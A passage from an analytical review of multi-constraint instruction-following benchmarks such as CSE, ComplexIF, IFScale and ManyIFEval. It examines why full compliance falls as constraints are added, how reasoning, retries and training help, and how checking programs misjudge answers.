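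Some models also produce answers in which most constraints fail at once. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused to answer about half of the solvable tasks they failed. Gemini 3.1 Pro often left out the tags that mark the final answer, so the program checked its reasoning as well as its final answer. These failures greatly lower the per-constraint rate but account for relatively few failed answers. The paper takes the median correlation across models, which would miss a problem that affects only a few.

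The paper also reports that models given a single constraint beat the prediction for independent constraints by 26 points. This happens because the prediction uses each constraint type's average pass rate across lists of all lengths, which is naturally lower than its pass rate when it is the only constraint. The gap can't be evidence that constraints help each other, since there is only one.

### The same check on ComplexIF

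Xu and colleagues tested 14 models in 2026 on ComplexIF's program-checked conversations, which have up to three constraints. The full pass rate fell quickly while the per-constraint rate hardly changed:

| Constraints | Full pass rate | Per-constraint rate | Product rule on the average | Product rule on each model, then averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.4% | 33.4% | | |
| 2 | 20.5% | 40.1% | 16.1% | 17.2% |
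| 3 | 12.5% | 37.6% | 5.3% | 6.2% |

The mix of models matters much less here. Applying the rule to each model separately raises the prediction by only about one point, and the measured rate at three constraints is still twice the prediction. Xu and colleagues found that all 14 models scored above their own predictions, which they attribute to shared task difficulty, meaning that on some tasks every constraint is hard to meet.

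Averaging over tasks of different difficulty can mislead in the same way as averaging over models. If a model meets each constraint 70% of the time in half of its tasks and 10% of the time in the other half, it meets three constraints together in 17% of tasks, rather than the 6% expected from its 40% average. ComplexIF's tasks vary this much. In a subset of 1,168 tasks that Xu and colleagues examined, all 14 models failed the same 421 tasks and all 14 solved another 46.

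This also explains why most models keep about a third of their single-constraint pass rate, $p$, when they have three constraints, whether they start at 16% or 41%. Under the product rule, the share they keep would be $p^2$, so a model starting at 16% would keep less than 3% of its rate. The actual share is higher because a model that meets one constraint is more likely to be working on an easier task, and therefore more likely to meet the others.

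The benchmark's rubric tasks show even more clustering. The full pass rate fell from 75.7% for tasks with one to three criteria to 28.3% for those with 15 to 20. In that last group, models met about 84% of the criteria. Applying the product rule to each model predicts a full pass rate of roughly 9%, less than a third of the measured rate. The group has only 24 tasks, so the exact figure is uncertain. The scoring may also add to the clustering, because an LLM judge grades all of a task's judged criteria in one call, so a generous or strict reading could affect several verdicts.

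### From ten constraints to 500

*How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFScale, a benchmark in which models write a business report containing a list of required words. The list grows from 10 words to 500. When the list had 500 words, the best of 20 models from seven providers included 68% of them.

This is a per-constraint rate, and a report with 68% of the words is missing 160 of the 500. If failures were independent, a model would have to include each word 99.86% of the time to include all 500 in half of its reports. Every constraint is also of the same lexical type, one of the types that held up best in CSE, so IFScale is weak evidence of how well models follow 500 varied rules.

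The 68% is also out of date. Nearly a year later, Arize, a company that sells tools for monitoring AI systems, repeated the test with newer models in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions in one year*. It describes the improvement as roughly tenfold. Three older models in its results began to miss words once the list passed about 100.

Distyl AI's project page for IFScale describes three patterns of decline and a tendency to favour instructions early in the list. CSE found no consistent effect of position in its much shorter lists.

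Eliav (2026) ran a more varied test in *Prompt Design at Scale*, giving five models between 10 and 160 rules for a short essay. Every list included the same five rules: a word-count range, a number of paragraphs, a first word, a closing sentence and a ban on exclamation marks. The other rules required or banned particular words. Each model wrote 160 essays at each list length, and programs checked them in July 2026.

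The last column of the table shows what the full pass rate at 40 rules would have been if the average success rate per rule had stayed where it was at ten:

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules | Product rule for 40, from the result at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% | 71% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% | 52% |
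| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 28% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% | 12% |

With 120 or 160 rules, none of the five models wrote an essay that followed all of them. Qwen 27B's full-compliance rate is close to what the product rule predicts, but the stronger models' rates fall far faster than predicted. For Claude Sonnet 5 with 80 rules, the product rule predicts that 60% of essays would pass, but none of the 160 did.

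Eliav points out that longer lists have easier rules on average, because the five fixed rules, which are harder than the word rules, make up half of a ten-rule list but only 3% of a 160-rule one. This should have slowed the decline in scores, so it can't explain why they fell so fast. Some of the decline could come from lists that no essay can satisfy. But at 80 rules, Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote three perfect essays and Qwen 27B wrote one, so at least some of those lists can be satisfied.

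The format of the rules made little difference to most models. The exception was Gemini 3.5 Flash, which did much worse at 40 and 80 rules when they were in prose or a table than when they were in plain text. In those two formats, it often produced a fragment of its own checking instead of an essay. Its scores in the results table average over all the formats, so they understate how well it could follow long plain-text lists.

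### Does each constraint become harder in company?

On ComplexIF, Xu and colleagues found that the compliance rate per constraint was no lower with three constraints than with one. They therefore attribute the fall in full compliance to the growing chance of missing at least one constraint as more are added.

ManyIFEval suggests that models are more likely to fail each constraint when it is part of a long list. Harada and colleagues predicted how often models would satisfy every constraint in a prompt by multiplying the success rates of its constraints. For prompts with ten constraints, the predictions were off by 34 points on average when those rates came from testing each constraint on its own, but by only 2 points when they came from ten-constraint prompts. The small error in the second case means the failures were close to independent. Harder constraint types in the longer prompts can't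 explain the difference, because the method uses a separate rate for each type.

GPT-4o met single constraints 94% of the time. At that rate, it would have passed about 54% of the ten-constraint prompts, but it passed 21%. The product rule explains the fall from 94% to 54%, and the remaining 33 points come mostly from constraints becoming harder to meet together. This second effect is much larger for GPT-5.5 on CSE. Its single-constraint rate of 98.4% would give 88% full compliance with eight constraints, but its per-constraint rate with eight was 80.2%, which gives 17%.

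This is compatible with CSE's claim that constraints don't interfere with each other. CSE looked for particular pairs that clash and found almost none. A model can still do worse on every constraint because the list is long.

Much of the disagreement arises because the benchmarks test different numbers of constraints. ComplexIF stops at three, where the effect is small in the other benchmarks too. In ManyIFEval, the per-constraint rate, averaged over all models and settings, fell by about 2 points between one and three constraints and by 9 between one and ten. CSE's average fell by 9 points between one and three, but more than half of that comes from Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, the three models that most often left out the answer tags. Without them, the average fell by 5 points between one and three constraints and by 24 between one and eight.

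ComplexIF's flat rate is also weak evidence, because the benchmark kept only tasks that a strong model could solve, and this filter removes more of the difficult three-constraint combinations than of the difficult single constraints. The per-constraint rate rose from 33.4% to 40.1% when a second constraint was added. The extra constraint is unlikely to have helped, so the one- and two-constraint tasks probably differ in difficulty, and that difference could hide a small drop in compliance.

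The size of the drop also depends on the model. On ManyIFEval, o3-mini at high effort fell from 100% with one constraint to 98% with ten, while Qwen2.5-72B fell from 95% to 75%. Claude Sonnet 5 passed 94% of Eliav's ten-rule lists but lost most of its full passes between 20 and 40 rules. A model that seems unaffected by extra constraints may not have been tested with enough of them to show a drop.

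## Why does full compliance fall, and what raises it?

Full compliance falls partly because every added constraint is another chance to fail. But in ManyIFEval and CSE, models also met each individual constraint less often in longer lists, which the extra chances to fail don't explain. One possible reason is that constraints interfere with each other inside the model, so it handles each one worse. Another is that all the constraints apply to the same text, so each one leaves fewer ways to satisfy the rest, which would make the task harder for any writer.

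| Explanation | A constraint's pass rate in a longer list | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulation: each constraint adds a separate chance of failure | stays the same | making each constraint more reliable |
| Interference: the model handles a constraint worse when it has others | falls, even if the constraints apply to separate parts of the answer | shorter lists, or separating constraints that clash |
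| Shared text: each constraint narrows the choices left for the others | falls, but only if the constraints apply to the same text | drafting and revising, or easier combinations |

All three can be true at once.

### Do constraints fail together?

The main case for accumulation is the weak link between failures on different constraints in CSE. Besides the low average correlation already mentioned (0.067), *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* reports that 54% of the pairs are within 0.05 of zero. (These figures come from lists of four or more constraints, because shorter lists rarely contain the same pair.)

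Correlations are strongest between constraints that depend on the same feature of the text. The correlation between an acrostic and an exact number of sentences is 0.50, since an answer with one sentence too many fails both. It is 0.52 between a required table and a required bullet list, and 0.49 between two constraints on the numbers in the text. Grouping constraints by the feature they depend on predicts which ones fail together, whereas grouping them by CSE's own categories, such as lexical and structural, does not.

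The paper concludes that constraints don't interfere with one another and that no choice of constraints can soften the decline. The correlations don't establish either point, because they show whether two constraints fail in the same answers, not whether adding one makes the other harder to meet. Suppose a model meets constraint A 90% of the time without constraint B and 50% of the time with it, whether or not it meets B. The correlation between A and B is then zero, although adding B lowers A's pass rate by 40 percentage points. A better test would compare A's pass rate in lists with and without B.

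The paper also misreads the sign of the correlations. It treats a negative correlation as evidence that two constraints are easier together. If the pass rates are $p_A$ and $p_B$ and the correlation is $\varphi$, the probability of meeting both is

$$p_A p_B + \varphi\sqrt{p_A(1-p_A)\,p_B(1-p_B)},$$

so a positive correlation is the one that helps. Two constraints with pass rates of 50% and a correlation of 0.5 hold together 37.5% of the time, rather than 25%. Constraints that depend on the same feature therefore cost less in combination, though partly because they overlap, as an acrostic and a sentence count do.

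Failures are also not close to independent for the two best models. Claude Opus 4.7 met 80.2% of constraints in lists of five. If its failures were independent, it would have fully passed about 33% of those tasks, but it passed at least half. GPT-5.5 met 85.8% of constraints in lists of six, which would give a full pass rate of about 40% under independence, and it also passed at least half. Both models' failures must have been concentrated in fewer answers than independence would imply.

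The paper gives another argument that the number of constraints matters and their difficulty doesn't. It divides the lists of each length into thirds by the difficulty of their constraints. With one constraint, models pass 94% of the easy third and 44% of the hard third, but with twelve, the longest length, they pass only about 1.5% of either. However, the results would converge even if difficulty mattered a great deal, because a random list of twelve nearly always mixes easy and hard types, so the easy and hard thirds contain much the same constraints.

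### What the "synergy" figure measures

The CSE paper defines "synergy" as the actual full pass rate minus the rate predicted if the constraints were independent. It falls from 26 points with one constraint to 14 with four and about 1 with twelve.

The previous section attributed those 26 points to a baseline averaged over lists of all lengths, which is consistent with the figures. Models passed 70.7% of single-constraint tasks, so a gap of 26.4 points puts the baseline at about 44%. That is close to 42.8%, the share of constraints that models met across all lengths.

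If accumulation were the only cause, each constraint type would have the same pass rate at every length, and this choice of baseline would make no difference. The 26 points mostly reflect how much less often models meet a constraint when it appears with others, which is evidence that accumulation is not the only cause.

### One rule that breaks another

Results on StyleMBPP's line-length rule, which Harada and colleagues set at 79 characters, are a much clearer sign that constraints interfere with each other. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's compliance with this rule fell from 97% when it was given alone to 2% when it was combined with the other five, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell from 99% to 20%. The six rules can be followed together, since GPT-4o did so in 68% of its programs.

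Another rule requires the notice of the MIT License, a standard software licence. This adds a block of legal text, which a model may reproduce from memory without fitting it to the line limit. Harada and colleagues didn't test whether the notice is the cause, but Claude's results do fit a clash between two particular rules. If a prompt has $n$ rules drawn at random from the six, it contains both members of a given pair with probability $n(n-1)/30$. Suppose Claude always failed when both were present:

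| Rules in the prompt | Prompts containing the pair | Highest possible full pass rate | Claude 3.5 Sonnet's full pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7% | 93% | 84% |
| 3 | 20% | 80% | 67% |
| 4 | 40% | 60% | 48% |
| 5 | 67% | 33% | 29% |
| 6 | 100% | 0% | 1% |

With two to five rules, Claude scored somewhat below the maximum, as it would if it also made some unrelated mistakes. Claude followed a single rule 96% of the time, so if independent mistakes simply accumulated, it would follow all six rules 78% of the time, a much gentler fall than the one observed. The table doesn't show which rule is the second in the pair, but it shows that one bad pair could cause most of the decline.

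CSE's correlations would miss a clash like this. If a model always includes the licence notice, its success on that rule never varies and so can't correlate with anything.

CSE's deliberately impossible tasks were similarly one-sided. When a prompt banned a letter and also required words containing it, models included the words in 73% to 100% of cases and respected the ban in at most 7%. Adding two to six other constraints didn't change this pattern. So when one rule's pass rate drops sharply while the others hold steady, it makes sense to check for a conflict between rules before blaming the number of rules. In the StyleMBPP case, a short script could avoid the conflict by adding the licence notice afterwards, with its lines already wrapped.

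### Can a score measure conflict?

Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, tried to measure the tension among all the constraints in a list. They added ten constraints to each of 538 IFEval requests, then removed some at random to make shorter lists. Llama-3.3-70B met 88% of the constraints in lists of two and 66% in lists of ten.

To see whether conflict explained the fall, they gave the model each pair of constraints separately, several times. A response that broke at least one of the two counted towards a possible "soft conflict", meaning a combination that is difficult but not impossible. If $c_{ij}$ is the share of such responses for constraints $i$ and $j$, the score of a list of $k$ constraints is

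$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i\neq j}c_{ij}.$$

The average score rose steadily with the length of the list, and Elder and colleagues suggest that inherent conflicts are part of the reason for falling compliance. But the formula would produce this rise anyway. The sum covers $k(k-1)$ ordered pairs, so after division by $k$ the score is $k-1$ times the average for one pair. Dividing by $k-1$ removes the trend:

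| Constraints | Average conflict score | Average per pair |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| 6 | 1.17 | 0.23 |
| 8 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 2.03 | 0.23 |

Even the 0.23 could arise without any conflict. If a model meets each of two constraints 88% of the time, independently, it breaks at least one in $1-0.88^2$, or about 23%, of its responses. A measure of conflict would have to subtract the failures expected from each constraint alone.

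The score still has some use as a warning. Lists with higher scores had lower compliance, with a correlation of −0.79 for two constraints and −0.37 for ten. The figure for ten is more informative, because with two constraints the score and the outcome measure almost the same thing. That correlation could arise because some pairs conflict or because some lists contain harder constraints. The score does reflect real conflicts, since the average for ten constraints rose by 18% when Elder and colleagues left out their checks for contradictory values. It can't detect conflicts that arise only when three constraints are combined, such as limits on the number of words, the number of sentences and the words per sentence.

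### Rules that don't share a text

*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) argues that ordinary benchmarks can't separate a model's limits from the difficulty of the combined task. Choosing compatible constraints removes contradictions, but each constraint still narrows the options for satisfying the others. Kutomanov's example is the line-length result, where the data don't show how much of the drop from 97% to 2% comes from the model and how much from a harder task.

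The same problem affects lists of required words, though they look much simpler. IFScale, which gives the model up to 500 required words, rejects an answer that merely lists them and makes the model try again. The task would be trivial if the answer didn't have to be a coherent report. It is difficult because all the words must fit into one text, which gets harder as the list grows.

For the number of constraints to be a clean measure of load, Kutomanov requires each one to govern its own part of the answer. If $A_i$ is the set of acceptable versions of part $i$, the set of correct answers is then

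$$A_1 \times A_2 \times \cdots \times A_k.$$

Any acceptable version of one part can be combined with any acceptable version of another, so adding a constraint doesn't restrict how the model can meet the others.

Kutomanov's alternative test gives the model a meaningless text and a list of replacement rules, such as replacing "lamp" with "river". That rule has one correct result wherever "lamp" appears and doesn't affect any other word. A program works out the correct text in advance and checks every replacement.

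GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, could handle about 37 rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly, but only 18 or 19 at the highest density of replacements. These estimates come from 2,958 requests and 642,430 replacements. The rules can't restrict one another, so the drop in accuracy as their number grew must come from a limit of the model, at least in this case, rather than from the text they share.

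The figure of 37 doesn't carry over to ordinary constraints. GPT-4o, a larger model from the same family, met a single ManyIFEval constraint only 94% of the time, so it would miss the 95% standard with just one. Reaching 95% also doesn't mean that most texts were entirely correct. Requests had about 217 replacements on average, and if each replacement had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, a text with that many would almost never be perfect.

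Chances to fail can also accumulate within one constraint. Kutomanov points out that "no commas" is a requirement on every sentence, and one comma breaks it. CSE's ban on repeated words works the same way. A model with a 97.5% chance of avoiding repetition at each word would pass only 28% of the time on a 50-word text. This may be one reason constraints on the whole text are so fragile, although CSE's ban on a single letter also applies throughout and hardly becomes harder to follow in longer lists.

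### Does the order of constraints matter?

A constraint's position had no consistent effect on whether models met it, which suggests that they don't fail simply by losing track of part of a list. CSE shuffles its constraints, and the correlation between position and success averaged only 0.029 in absolute value, with no consistent direction across list lengths. Elder and colleagues also found no consistent pattern across models. In ComplexIF's conversations, Xu and colleagues found that models met constraints from the opening message as often as those stated just before the final answer.

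Zeng and colleagues found in *Order Matters* (2025) that the order of constraints can change performance by up to 25%. Kutomanov reports that models of various sizes and designs did best when the constraints went from hard to easy.

The two findings can both be correct because one concerns a constraint's position and the other concerns whether hard constraints come before easy ones. Suppose a prompt has one hard and one easy constraint, and a model meets each 90% of the time when the hard one comes first but 70% of the time when the easy one does. Averaged over shuffled prompts, the model meets the first and second constraints equally often, 80% of the time. A study of position would therefore find no effect, even though the model does better when the hard constraint comes first. CSE could test this by comparing the prompts that happen to run from hard to easy with the rest, but its paper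 reports only the effect of position.

Averages can also hide opposite tendencies in different models. Kutomanov describes experiments by Li and colleagues in which GPT-4 more often included words from early in a list, while Llama 3 8B more often included late ones.

Position matters more when models have much more to keep track of. In IFScale, models missed words at similar rates throughout short lists, but in lists of around 150 to 200 words they missed noticeably more of the late ones. Kutomanov also reports that in MMMT-IF, a 2024 test with conversations of up to 20 turns, repeating all the requirements at the end raised the share that models met by 22 points on average. Finding old requirements was evidently part of the difficulty there, although Xu and colleagues saw no such problem within ten messages.

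### Why reasoning helps when a plan does not

Letting a model reason before it answers produced large gains on ComplexIF's program-checked tasks, at a considerable cost in output. Xu and colleagues switched reasoning on and off in two models and varied its amount in a third:

| Model | Full pass rate, least reasoning | Full pass rate, most reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 16.0% | 28.0% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 22.3% | 37.6% |
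| GPT-OSS 120B | 12.7% | 23.1% |

The Qwen models' average output grew from about 700 tokens to between 5,300 and 6,100. By comparison, moving from the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 to the 27-billion-parameter one, without reasoning, added only about seven points.

The CSE paper tested a prompt that told models to plan before writing and found practically no effect. With eight constraints, the fitted per-constraint rate was 64% with or without the prompt. GPT-5.5, the strongest model, reached its 50% threshold slightly earlier with it. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 always produced the requested plan, so they weren't ignoring the prompt. DeepSeek V4 Pro produced one 56% of the time.

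These results are compatible because the experiments varied different things. Xu and colleagues compared short outputs with outputs several times as long, which left room to draft, check and revise. In the CSE experiment, the planning prompt and its control had the same token limit. Two of the three models tested, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, already reasoned at length, so asking for a plan added little. The larger token limit mentioned earlier helped DeepSeek far more than the planning prompt did.

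A plan also can't guarantee that a response will meet many structural constraints, such as word counts, because a model has to write a sentence before it can count the words. Revision doesn't always fix the errors. In one CSE task, Claude Opus 4.7 had to write seven sentences whose word counts read the same forwards and backwards. It drafted, counted and corrected them, but the final counts were 8, 9, 12, 20, 12, 10 and 9, so two of the three pairs that should have matched were each off by one word.

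On ManyIFEval, reasoning seems to raise full compliance mainly by helping the model follow each constraint more reliably. When Harada and colleagues raised o3-mini's reasoning effort from low to high, the share of constraints it followed in lists of ten rose from 94% to 98%. By the product rule, full compliance should then rise from 54% to 82%, and it actually rose from 53% to 78%.

Reasoning helped less with the clash in StyleMBPP. With all six rules, o3-mini's full pass rate was 18% at low effort, 15% at medium and 37% at high, all well below GPT-4o's 68%.

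### Retries and corrections

In CSE, asking a model to check and revise its answer, or giving it five attempts, let it handle one or two more constraints before its full pass rate dropped below half. Checking and revising raised the full pass rate by 11.5 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 for GPT-5.5, but made no difference for Claude Opus 4.7.

Five attempts produced maximum gains of 22 to 24 points for the three models tested, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick. If the attempts had been independent, the maximum gains would have been 51 to 54 points. The models kept failing the same tasks, even though nearly all of their answers differed.

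Random slips can't explain this, since another attempt would usually avoid them. A clash between constraints or a single constraint that the model can't meet could explain it. Grok 4.1, for instance, almost never met seven of CSE's 36 types, even when they were the only constraint. About 60% of lists of four randomly chosen types would include at least one of those seven, and no reasonable number of retries would help for those lists.

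The five-attempt result also assumes that someone can identify the successful answer. CSE uses a program for this, but often none is available. Elder and colleagues measured how much this matters by having Llama-3.3-70B write five revisions of each answer to a ten-constraint prompt. The per-constraint rate rose from 66% to 70% when the model chose the best revision, and to about 75% when a program chose. The model correctly judged whether an answer met a constraint only 73% of the time.

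Choosing among five revisions of a draft gave better results than choosing among five new answers. But explaining to the model how its draft had broken a constraint slightly reduced the gain.

### Training on combined constraints

Developers can also train a model on tasks with several constraints, using programs to score its answers. Salmani-Zarchi, Rahimi and colleagues did this in *MDP-GRPO* (2026), using 3,000 prompts with one to six constraints each. The reward for an answer was the share of the prompt's constraints that it met.

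Their starting point was GRPO, a standard method of reinforcement learning. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, eight in the main experiments, and training makes the better ones more likely. The strength of the push depends on how an answer's reward $r_i$ compares with the group's mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma+\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero.

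This formula works poorly with combined constraints. If all eight answers meet three constraints out of five, every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. The formula also doesn't account for the group's overall quality, so an answer that meets one constraint when the other seven answers meet none gets the same $A_i$ as a perfect answer when the other seven each miss one.

MDP-GRPO adds a comparison with a fixed standard, a reward of 0.5, so an answer can count as good or bad even when the whole group scores the same. It also varies the randomness of the answers within a group, limits the size of each update and penalises poor answers more strongly than it rewards good ones. The table shows full pass rates before and after training:

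| Model | Test | Before | Ordinary GRPO | MDP-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | new 500-prompt test | 18.8% | 29.0% | 32.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | IFEval | 45.1% | 62.4% | 64.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | FollowBench | 52.9% | 53.2% | 57.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | new 500-prompt test | 20.8% | 24.8% | 25.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | IFEval | 46.8% | 58.5% | 59.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | FollowBench | 59.8% | 58.9% | 59.1% |

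Most of the improvement came from ordinary GRPO. On the new test, the additions gave Gemma 19 more fully correct answers out of 500, a difference that could be due to chance. Training helped most with constraints on format, punctuation and length. It barely raised scores on FollowBench, which includes content and style constraints, and Llama's score didn't improve.

Gemma's gain on the new test is about what better reliability on each constraint would produce. Its per-constraint rate rose from 54.8% to 70.3%. Under the product rule, full compliance on a prompt with four constraints would then rise from 9% to 24%, or 15 points. The measured gain over all prompts was 14 points.

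Even after training, compliance fell as constraints were added. With five constraints, the best version met all of them on roughly 20% of prompts, compared with about 12% for ordinary GRPO. Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues trained only models with two or three billion parameters, so we don't know how much a leading model would gain from the same training.

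## When does a checking program misjudge an answer?

A checking program always gives the same verdict on the same answer, so if the verdict is wrong, more test runs won't average out the error. Such errors matter more in combined tests, because a single false failure fails the whole answer. If a checker wrongly rejected 2% of satisfied constraints, independently of one another, it would reject 4% of perfect answers to two-constraint tasks and 22% of perfect answers to twelve-constraint tasks. Some of the fall in full compliance on long lists of constraints could therefore come from the checker.

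Real error rates can be much higher than 2%. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* reports an audit of an early version of CSE, which had 30 constraint types. The audit found 5,733 doubtful verdicts, about 10% of all failures. Most failures were genuine, so it is more informative to measure errors against the constraints that models actually met. The program wrongly rejected 18% to 20% of those, depending on which of the paper's two totals for failures is right.

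### Finding the answer in the response

A checker first has to separate the answer from the text around it. Nearly two-thirds of the doubtful verdicts in the early version of CSE came from notes that models had added to their answers. For example, a model would write an essay without the letter "j" and then add a note saying it had avoided "j". The program checked the note too, so the answer failed.

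CSE now asks models to put the final answer between two tags, and the program checks only that part. If a response has no tags, the program checks all of it, including any reasoning. Twelve of the 15 models used the tags in at least 90% of their responses, but DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 73%, Kimi K2.6 in 67% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in only 47%.

The CSE paper reasonably counts missing tags as a failure to follow instructions, but the resulting score is a poor measure of how well a model meets the constraints themselves. Gemini fully passed 39% of the solvable tasks. If none of its untagged responses passed, about 84% of its tagged ones did, well above GPT-5.5's 64% over all its tasks. This doesn't show that Gemini is the better model, because it may have used the tags mostly on easier tasks, but its rank clearly depends on how the program handles missing tags.

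The extraction program can also pick out the wrong text. Some models quoted the instruction about tags while reasoning, and an earlier version of the program took the first tag as the start of the answer. This affected at least 7,581 results. For logic puzzles, which require an answer in JSON, the program extracted everything from the first opening brace to the last closing one, which produced invalid JSON if a response contained two objects. That error caused 1,051 false failures, and correcting it would raise DeepSeek V4 Pro's pass rate on the puzzles from 15% to 59%. The paper's final results include fixes for both errors.

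Sometimes a model uses up its output limit on reasoning, so the checking program can't find a complete answer. A larger limit reduces this problem but makes testing more expensive. In the main results, only Claude Opus 4.7 had a larger limit, which lifted it to second place, so the ranking compares models under unequal conditions.

A benchmark also needs a rule for scoring missing responses. CSE left out 397 of Claude Opus 4.7's 4,527 tasks, 340 because a content filter blocked them and 57 because of technical errors. But it counted a failure when GPT-5.2 itself declined to answer a solvable task. Counting Claude's missing responses as failures would lower its full pass rate from about 50% to 45%, but it would still rank second.

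### What counts as a word?

After extraction, the program divides the answer into units, and reasonable programs can do this differently. Suppose a task asks for a sentence of exactly eight words, with "soft" as the third word. A model writes:

> The harbour's soft lamps rock in the wind.

One program splits the text at spaces. Another also separates the possessive ending from its noun, as many language-processing tools do.

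| | Split at spaces | Possessive ending separated |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the sentence | The / harbour's / soft | The / harbour / 's / soft |
| Number of words | 8 | 9 |
| Third word | "soft" | "'s" |
| Verdict | pass | fail |

One apostrophe changes the results for both constraints. Most readers would agree with the first program's result, but the second program's is correct by its own definition.

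COLLIE-v1 works like the second program. One of its source sentences is "Just from last year winning it, that's motivation enough," she said. It has 11 words by an ordinary count, but the task made from it requires exactly 15. That target makes sense only if the program counts each curly quotation mark as a word and splits "that's" into three. Another task requires 14 words because its 13-word source sentence contains "Grannis's", which counts as two. Hyphens don't split words, so "Chester-le-Street" counts as one.

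A model can still meet a 15-word target by writing plain words without apostrophes or quotation marks, which the program will count correctly. But the program may reject a correct sentence that contains a contraction or dialogue. Closing quotation marks can also count as words. If the program treats paragraph tasks the same way, it would not count a sentence ending in the dialogue "Meet me by the rock." as ending in "rock".

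CSE reduces the ambiguity by defining "word" in most of the instructions that depend on word counts. A word is anything between spaces, so "state-of-the-art" and "don't" each count as one word and, oddly, so does a dash with a space on either side. The definition makes the prompt longer, but it gives the model the rule for counting.

### What counts as a sentence?

An error in splitting sentences can affect even more constraints. Suppose a task asks for a paragraph of three sentences, with eight words in each, "wall" at the end of the second sentence, and the word "lamps" somewhere in the text. This answer meets all four constraints:

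> Old Capt. Moss ties up his fishing boat. The soft lamps glow along the harbour wall. A bell rings, and the tide turns slowly.

The early CSE program started a new sentence at every space after a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark. That rule would cut this answer after "Capt.":

| Constraint | Correct split | Split after "Capt." |
|---|---|---|
| Three sentences | 3, met | 4, not met |
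| Eight words in each | 8, 8, 8, met | 2, 6, 8, 8, not met |
| Second sentence ends in "wall" | "wall", met | "boat", not met |
| Contains "lamps" | met | met |

One abbreviation lowers the per-constraint rate for this answer from 100% to 25%. The answer still passes only the lexical constraint, which doesn't depend on where sentences end. The same rule can also miss a sentence boundary. When a question mark comes before a closing quotation mark, the program would join the question to the next sentence because no space directly follows the question mark.

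Yao and colleagues used a more sophisticated sentence splitter from NLTK, a widely used Python toolkit for language processing. In the released COLLIE-v1 tasks, it handles "Mr.", "Mrs." and "Dr." correctly, but not every abbreviation. It split a source sentence beginning "The Hon. Val went" after "Hon.", so the task requires a paragraph whose last sentence begins "Val went". A model that restored the missing words would probably still pass, because the checker would split the sentence in the same place.

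Lists, tables and code cause similar trouble. In a numbered list, the full stop after each number looks like the end of a sentence. In one case from the CSE audit, the program counted eight sentences in an answer that had five because it included full stops inside a block of code. A later review sampled answers that had narrowly failed a rule about the order or length of sentences. Between 33% and 59% of these failures were false because the program had treated tables, bullet lists or JSON as prose.

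CSE now removes such material before splitting the text, but the paper lists this fix for only six constraint types. The exact sentence count and the acrostic aren't among them, although both depend on sentence boundaries. If their checkers still use the old method, they could count a different number of sentences in the same answer than the updated checkers do.

This kind of error becomes more likely as constraints are added. Three of CSE's 36 types ask for a table, a bullet list or blocks of code. Before the program removes incompatible combinations, a random list of four types has a 31% chance of including at least one of these three, and a list of twelve has a 72% chance. A longer list is also more likely to include constraints that depend on sentences. Faulty sentence splitting could therefore make the decline in scores look steeper than it is. It could also explain part of the correlation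 between the acrostic and the sentence count, because one bad split makes both fail.

Splitting text into paragraphs raises a simpler version of the problem. Some of COLLIE's source texts separate paragraphs with a single line break and others with a blank line. A checker that treats only blank lines as breaks would count two paragraphs as one if a single line break separated them.

### When the wording and the program disagree

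A program can split an answer correctly and still test the wrong condition. Yao and colleagues' description of sent03 seems to contain this kind of error. The example instruction requires words of "less than six characters", but the formula beside it allows six, so a six-letter word such as "gentle" would break the instruction and still pass the check.

The released tasks don't have this fault. Their instructions specify words with "at most" a given number of characters, and the program tests for "less than or equal to" that number. The mismatch is an error in a table of simplified examples, so it shouldn't have affected any scores.

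Some mismatches in the early version of CSE affected scores. Prompts used the phrase "is above" to describe the position of one object relative to another, and models copied that phrase into their JSON answers. The program accepted only "above", so it rejected 92 correct descriptions. Also, 106 of 189 logic puzzles had more than one valid solution, but the program accepted only the one stored with the puzzle. The current version accepts any solution that fits the clues.

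Another possible mismatch remains in the published list of constraints. One instruction asks for alternating short and long sentences, but its check requires the odd-numbered sentences to be the short ones. An answer that starts with a long sentence and then alternates follows the instruction but fails the check.

Some rejections of this sort are correct. The audit includes 101 answers that marked list items with asterisks when the instruction specified hyphens. The lists look much the same to a reader, but the models didn't follow the instruction, and a program that reads the list might depend on the difference.

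### Strict and loose checks

IFEval scores each response twice to allow for stray text. The strict check uses the response as written. The loose check also tries versions with the first line, the last line or the asterisks removed, in every combination. This gives eight versions, including the original, and a constraint counts as met if any version meets it. In November 2023, the loose check raised the share of prompts on which GPT-4 met every constraint from 76.89% to 79.30%, a difference of 13 prompts.

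The loose check corrects some false failures but introduces false passes. If a user asks for no commas and the response's only comma is in its first line, "Sure, here is your summary", the response passes because the program also checks a version without that line. This is sensible when the line only introduces the answer, but the program deletes the first line whatever it contains, so a poem whose only comma is in its opening line also passes.

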